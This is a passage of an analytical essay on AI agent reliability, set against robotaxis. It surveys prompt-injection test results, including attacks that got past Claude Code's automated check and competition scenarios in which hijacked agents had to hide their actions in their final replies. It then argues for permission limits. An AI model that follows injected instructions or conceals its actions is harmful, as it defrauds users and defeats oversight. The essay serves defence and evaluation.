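After 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is over 99%. A program can make 1,000 attempts in an evening, more than a protester with traffic cones could. The attacker may also be able to practise on their own subscription to the same agent, where the victim won't see the failed attempts.

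Once an attack succeeds, the attacker can reuse it, so 0.1% is no longer the relevant rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. When the researchers later repeated attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, which is at least 500 times the 0.1% rate.

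The competition also gives some idea of how well the formula describes real attackers. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 each. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have broken about 80% of the scenarios at least once, but they broke 13 of them, or 35%.

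So the successes were concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak or where participants, who could choose their targets, tried harder. The simple formula was too pessimistic about most scenarios, but a model that resisted 99.5% of attempts still failed in more than a third of the scenarios. Unlike many real attackers, participants could also read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they needed to cause.

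### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic reported a much better result in August 2026. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents in July on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, with ten attempts at each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Trajectory Labs ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both with and without an automated check on the agent's actions.

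| Agent | With its automated check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

*Share of attack attempts that succeeded, as reported by Anthropic.*

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models when the check was on. If the attempts were independent, the calculation that RAND applied to fatal crashes rules out a true success rate above about 0.42%, or one in 240, with 95% confidence. That is a good result, but an attacker with a success rate just below that limit would still have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

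The attempts weren't fully independent, because each scenario was tried ten times. If all ten tries at a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 72 attempts and rule out only rates above about 4%. The true limit is somewhere between that figure and the limit for fully independent attempts.

Both limits also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The testers had tuned them against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that wasn't among those tested. The results therefore show how the newer models handle attacks prepared for a different model, but a criminal can tune attacks against Opus 5 directly.

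Attacks prepared for one model can still be a serious test of another. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Tuning the attacks on a strong model was therefore sensible, and the 19% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol shows that they could work. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist whatever had broken Opus 4.7, which would favour Claude in this comparison.

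The results also provide little evidence of how much the automated check helps Claude, because the 0.09% success rate without it amounts to only two successes in 2,160 attempts. More attacks succeeded against OpenAI's agent without its check, and the check stopped about 70% of those. OpenAI released a new version of that check shortly before Anthropic published the figures. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to the browser with its own software, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

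### Attackers who adapt

Willison wrote the day after Anthropic's announcement that he would like more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's own account, got past Claude Code's check about 80% of the time. This is compatible with the 0 of 720 result, because Trajectory Labs tested a fixed set of attacks, whereas Rehberger looked for one that worked and then repeated it.

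Google DeepMind published a larger test of adaptive attackers in November. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used AI models as attackers that could revise each attempt in the light of earlier ones. They had 100 scenarios and up to 320 tries at each. The strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, produced these results:

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 tries | Scenarios resisted after all tries |
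|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon's results are close to the earlier example. If each try had a constant 0.1% chance of success, the model would resist in 86% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 73% after 320. By the end, it resisted in slightly fewer than that. Successes should slow down as attackers use up the easy scenarios, so the attackers may have been learning as they went, although 100 scenarios are too few to be sure.

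The choice of attacker made a large difference. When three weaker Gemini models attacked it, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 tries. A company testing it only against those attackers could have reported a perfect score. Kurakin and colleagues note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in the Gray Swan competition. Models have clearly become better at resisting known attacks, but that progress doesn't fully carry over to an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

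A finished product should do better than these figures suggest, because Google switched off the defences that normally surround its models. The attackers also only had to cause an unrelated action, usually a harmless one, so a model's reluctance to do harm gave it little protection. But Google was reporting an unflattering result about its own best model, which makes it easier to believe. The study didn't test Claude or GPT models as targets.

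The kind of work also matters. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in documents that models used to prepare compliance paperwork, and 10.7% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, though it was one of the three models that had resisted all 720 attempts with the check on. Four kinds of attack succeeded at most 5% of the time, so others must have succeeded much more often to produce that average. The figures also depend on how success is measured. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, put the average success rate at 19.6% when an AI model judged the outcome and at 15.4% when a simpler automatic rule did.

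### What updates and permissions can do

The ability to update defences everywhere within hours is less of an advantage for software agents than it first appears, because robotaxi companies can also send new software to their cars. Preparing a fix can also take much longer than distributing it. Microsoft protected all of Copilot's users without asking them to install anything, but it finished the patch about four months after Aim's report, and an attacker could have used the flaw throughout that time.

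An update may also fix only part of the problem. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past Claude Code's check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both groups, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. The update helped against unfamiliar attacks, but a patient attacker could still get past the check.

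Somebody has to notice an attack before anyone can start on a fix. A car with a cone on its bonnet stops in the street with its lights flashing, but a hijacked agent may give its user an ordinary-looking summary. In nearly all of the Gray Swan scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also met conditions such as hiding what the agent had done. The agent's log may show the action, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

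Limiting an agent's permissions limits the damage from an attack even if nobody notices it. Suppose an agent reads email from outside the company and can also make payments. Its developers could make the model a hundred times more resistant to hidden instructions, so that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds instead of one in 1,000. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would fall from 63% to 1%, but an attacker who made 100,000 attempts would again have a 63% chance. If the payment system instead allows the agent to pay only existing suppliers, and no more than $500 a day, those limits still hold after 100,000 attempts. In the earlier formula for expected loss, this reduces *c*, so the company doesn't have to rely on a low *f*, which the attacker can raise.

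Preventing information theft requires a different kind of limit, because a single leaked file can do lasting damage. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes such theft to a combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents it and is usually possible, but makes the agent less useful. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included options to keep outside messages from Copilot in some situations, and Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

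A company can sometimes avoid this loss by dividing the work. One agent reads a stranger's invoice without access to anything else, and passes only the invoice number, date and amount to a second agent that can make payments. Hidden text in the invoice might still cause the first agent to pass on a false amount, but the second agent never reads that text and so can't follow its instructions. This works well for an invoice, where three fields contain most of what matters, but less well for a customer's complaint, because the agent resolving it needs to read what the customer wrote.

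## School buses in Austin and open-ended requests to agents

A robotaxi passenger can ask only for a ride, and the company can refuse if the pickup point or destination is outside its service area. Few software agents have such clear operating limits. A customer who writes to a company's support agent, for example, can ask for anything, in any words.

### How Waymo widens and narrows its limits

In 2018 California let Waymo test cars without a driver in parts of Mountain View and four neighbouring towns. According to Waymo (2018), the permit covered roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, day and night, in fog and light rain. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) now includes all road types, speed limits and hours of the day, and all rain and fog. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. A car that encounters conditions outside its limits should be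 able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe.

Waymo took almost two years to open freeway rides to the public. After driving millions of freeway miles with a specialist on board, it announced in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) that employees in Phoenix would be the first to ride on freeways without one. Some paying passengers followed in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. By then, employees and their guests had been testing freeway rides for more than a year, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). Waymo also started with employees when it took driverless cars to San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver in July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported.

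Regulators slow the process further. In November 2025, the California DMV extended Waymo's permit from parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The state's Public Utilities Commission also had to approve Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which it did almost nine months later, in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). By contrast, a company that sells a general-purpose agent can accept a customer from an unfamiliar industry the same day.

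Waymo can also restrict where and when its cars drive after something goes wrong. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Waymo had not yet finished a permanent fix.

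Narrowing the limits gives engineers time, but they still have to find the right repair. On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area nevertheless entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began resuming it on June 25 with new software.

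### Illegal passes in Austin

Austin's school district has cameras on all its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally. In the first months of the 2025–26 school year, the cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses 19 times, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

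Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal regulator, NHTSA. Its cars are programmed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the release. The fault came from combining two reasonable features, much as Koopman's hardest road situations combine familiar objects.

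Engineers identified the problem in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The formal recall followed on December 10. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions from it. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, and it refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

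But the violations continued. The district's police chief said he had shown Waymo a video of another illegal pass on December 1, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. The NTSB lists two more on January 12 and 14, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. By mid-January, the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

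The district had also tried to help Waymo train its cars. A document published by the Oregon Legislature describes a test day in a parking lot with seven school buses from different manufacturers and two Waymo cars. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the work involved collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", and that its cars had improved materially since the software update (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article, *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses*, as a case in which training on a known problem didn't fix it.

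In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The repair was therefore incomplete, but it may still have helped. The update was finished only eight weeks after the first known incident. If there were 15 incidents in those eight weeks and 20 in the next 24 weeks of school, most came afterwards, yet the weekly rate fell by more than half. NHTSA hasn't published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, later changes may have worked where the first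 update and the test day hadn't.

### Why the repair was difficult

Stopped school buses are common, and Waymo knew which situation its cars were getting wrong. Koopman argues that a situation can be common for people and still be an edge case for a car if the training data underrepresents it. Small details also change what the car should do. For example, it must wait when a stop sign extends from the side of a bus but should ignore the sign when it is folded back.

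Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes such faults harder to remove, though he says he is speculating. In this approach, developers train one system to turn sensor data into driving decisions instead of writing separate parts for each stage. He thinks it produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering at the start, but if the system learns unwanted behaviour, engineers may struggle to find the training data that will change it. Waymo, however, traces the original fault to a conflict between two features and says a specific change resolved it.

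Both explanations could be right about different incidents. Waymo's recall covered cars that were stopping or had already stopped, but NewsNation described some videos of cars that didn't stop for the bus at all. The car on January 12 stopped and then received a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Changing the rule about priority vehicles would not have prevented either kind of failure. All of these failures look like the same offence to a bystander, so a company may fix one cause and believe it has solved the problem.

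As a simpler remedy, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets on school-day mornings and afternoons. Waymo's operating limits let it restrict its service by time of day, and it acted within hours after the flood. But it refused the district's request, although those hours are easy to specify. They are also busy hours for a taxi service, so the restriction would probably have been expensive.

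Waymo's defence was that people drive past stopped school buses too. The district has mailed more than 6,700 citations for this since August 2025, and Waymo's first 19 violations equal about 0.3% of that number. But the comparison favours Waymo only if its cars made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, and the district's figures don't include that share.

### The same request in different words

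Waymo knew which situation it needed to fix, but an agent's developers may not know which request will fail, because failure can depend on how someone phrases it. In their reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues tested this by having another model reword each task's instructions five times without changing the meaning. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields.

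Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues found this counterintuitive, since a tool failure is a real obstacle, while "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing. The newest models were generally only modestly better at handling rewording. This is a problem for a company that tests its agent on one version of each request, because customers will phrase the same request in many other ways.

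The study used twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources
- robustness to rewording, tool faults and changed formats
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does

The overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. To measure whether outcomes are consistent, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of successful runs for each task, *p*, and calculate

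(2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, because either result is perfectly consistent. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four. The measure therefore separates reliability from accuracy, but a better model can score lower. If an old model always fails a task and a new one solves it three times out of five, the score falls from 1 to 0.04, even though most users would prefer the new model. This may account for some of the gap between rising accuracy and nearly flat reliability, but it can't account for much, because this measure makes up only a ninth of the overall score.

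Reliability rose more on the simulated airline customer-service tasks than on the open-ended ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because the airline tasks are more structured and offer fewer ways to fail. This fits the argument that narrow work is easier to make reliable, but the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty and in how the researchers ran them. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

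On the open-ended tasks, the models also got no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent ones got worse. An agent can lack this ability even if its confidence is accurate on average. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which fifth of the tasks to hand to a person.

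Newer models have the same trouble with much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%, so they failed about 19 of the 136 groups on average.

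Each of those five models could get a correct answer in every group, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. This qualifies Patel's point that language models already have common sense, because a model may apply it to one version of a question and not to the next. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so the problem is probably worse for an agent that works from screenshots than for one that reads text.

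These results don't show how often models fail at ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong, which made the test harder than a random selection. They also tested the models on single questions, without tools. An agent can sometimes correct an error at a later step, but a long task also gives it more chances to make one.

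### A refund agent with a spending cap

A company may not need to anticipate every request if it limits what the agent can do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". Permissions and separate checks that the agent can't waive should enforce these limits, so they hold even when it completely misunderstands a request.

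A hypothetical online shop receives 200 refund claims a day, averaging $40 each. Half are valid, so a perfect agent would pay out $4,000 a day. The shop lets its agent read orders but not change them, and send money only to the card that paid for the order. The payment system rejects any refund above $100, so people handle claims above that amount. It also stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $5,000.

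These limits prevent the most expensive mistakes. If the agent misplaces a decimal point and tries to refund $4,999 instead of $49.99, the payment fails. If a strange message leads it to approve every claim, the shop loses at most $5,000 before the refunds stop. The agent can't delete the order database, whatever errors it makes. The developers don't have to predict the strange message or the wording of the claim for these limits to work.

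The agent could still make smaller mistakes. On an ordinary day it might pay ten invalid claims and refuse ten valid ones, and the daily total would still be exactly $4,000, as expected. At that rate, the shop would pay $146,000 a year to people who weren't entitled to it and refuse 3,650 valid claims. The spending cap would not stop any of these errors, so someone has to check a sample of both payments and refusals to find them.

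The shop can prevent some of these errors with a narrower tool. In the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for all the models. The shop's agent doesn't need to calculate amounts, because ordinary code can look up what the customer paid once the agent has chosen the order. The agent still has to decide whether the customer deserves the money, and unusual stories and unfamiliar wording matter in that decision.

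The agent can also do damage by saying something false. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. A spending cap doesn't limit what an agent promises. The shop's agent could tell a customer that a $400 refund is on its way, and the shop might have to honour that promise even though the agent had no power to issue the refund.

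A daily limit can also delay valid payments. If a product is defective and 300 extra customers make valid claims of $40 each, the shop owes another $12,000. On a normal day only $1,000 of the limit is left over, so the agent would need 12 days to pay them all. A person can raise the limit, but first has to find out whether a bad product or a bad agent caused the sudden increase.

The limits also make the agent less useful. A customer may ask the shop to send a replacement to her sister and put the price difference on a gift card. The refund agent can't do either, so it has to refuse or pass the request to a person. The shop could add tools for changing addresses and issuing gift cards, but each would create new ways to make a costly mistake. A general-purpose assistant with a web browser is much harder to restrict, because it can buy, book, send and delete on thousands of sites. Limiting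 an agent's actions works best where a company can list in advance the few that a job requires, but an agent limited this way is no longer open-ended.

A robotaxi company has much less freedom to remove dangerous actions than the shop does. Every trip requires the car to steer, accelerate and brake, and any of these can injure somebody at the wrong moment. A Waymo car that illegally passes a school bus uses the same controls as one that correctly passes a parked van, so no fixed restriction on those controls could prevent the first and allow the second. Lowering the car's top speed is the closest equivalent to a spending cap, and it reduces the force of a collision, but no useful speed limit would have stopped the Cruise car from dragging a pedestrian while pulling over. A car that can't move may block an ambulance, whereas the shop's agent can still handle most claims without the power to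 make large refunds.
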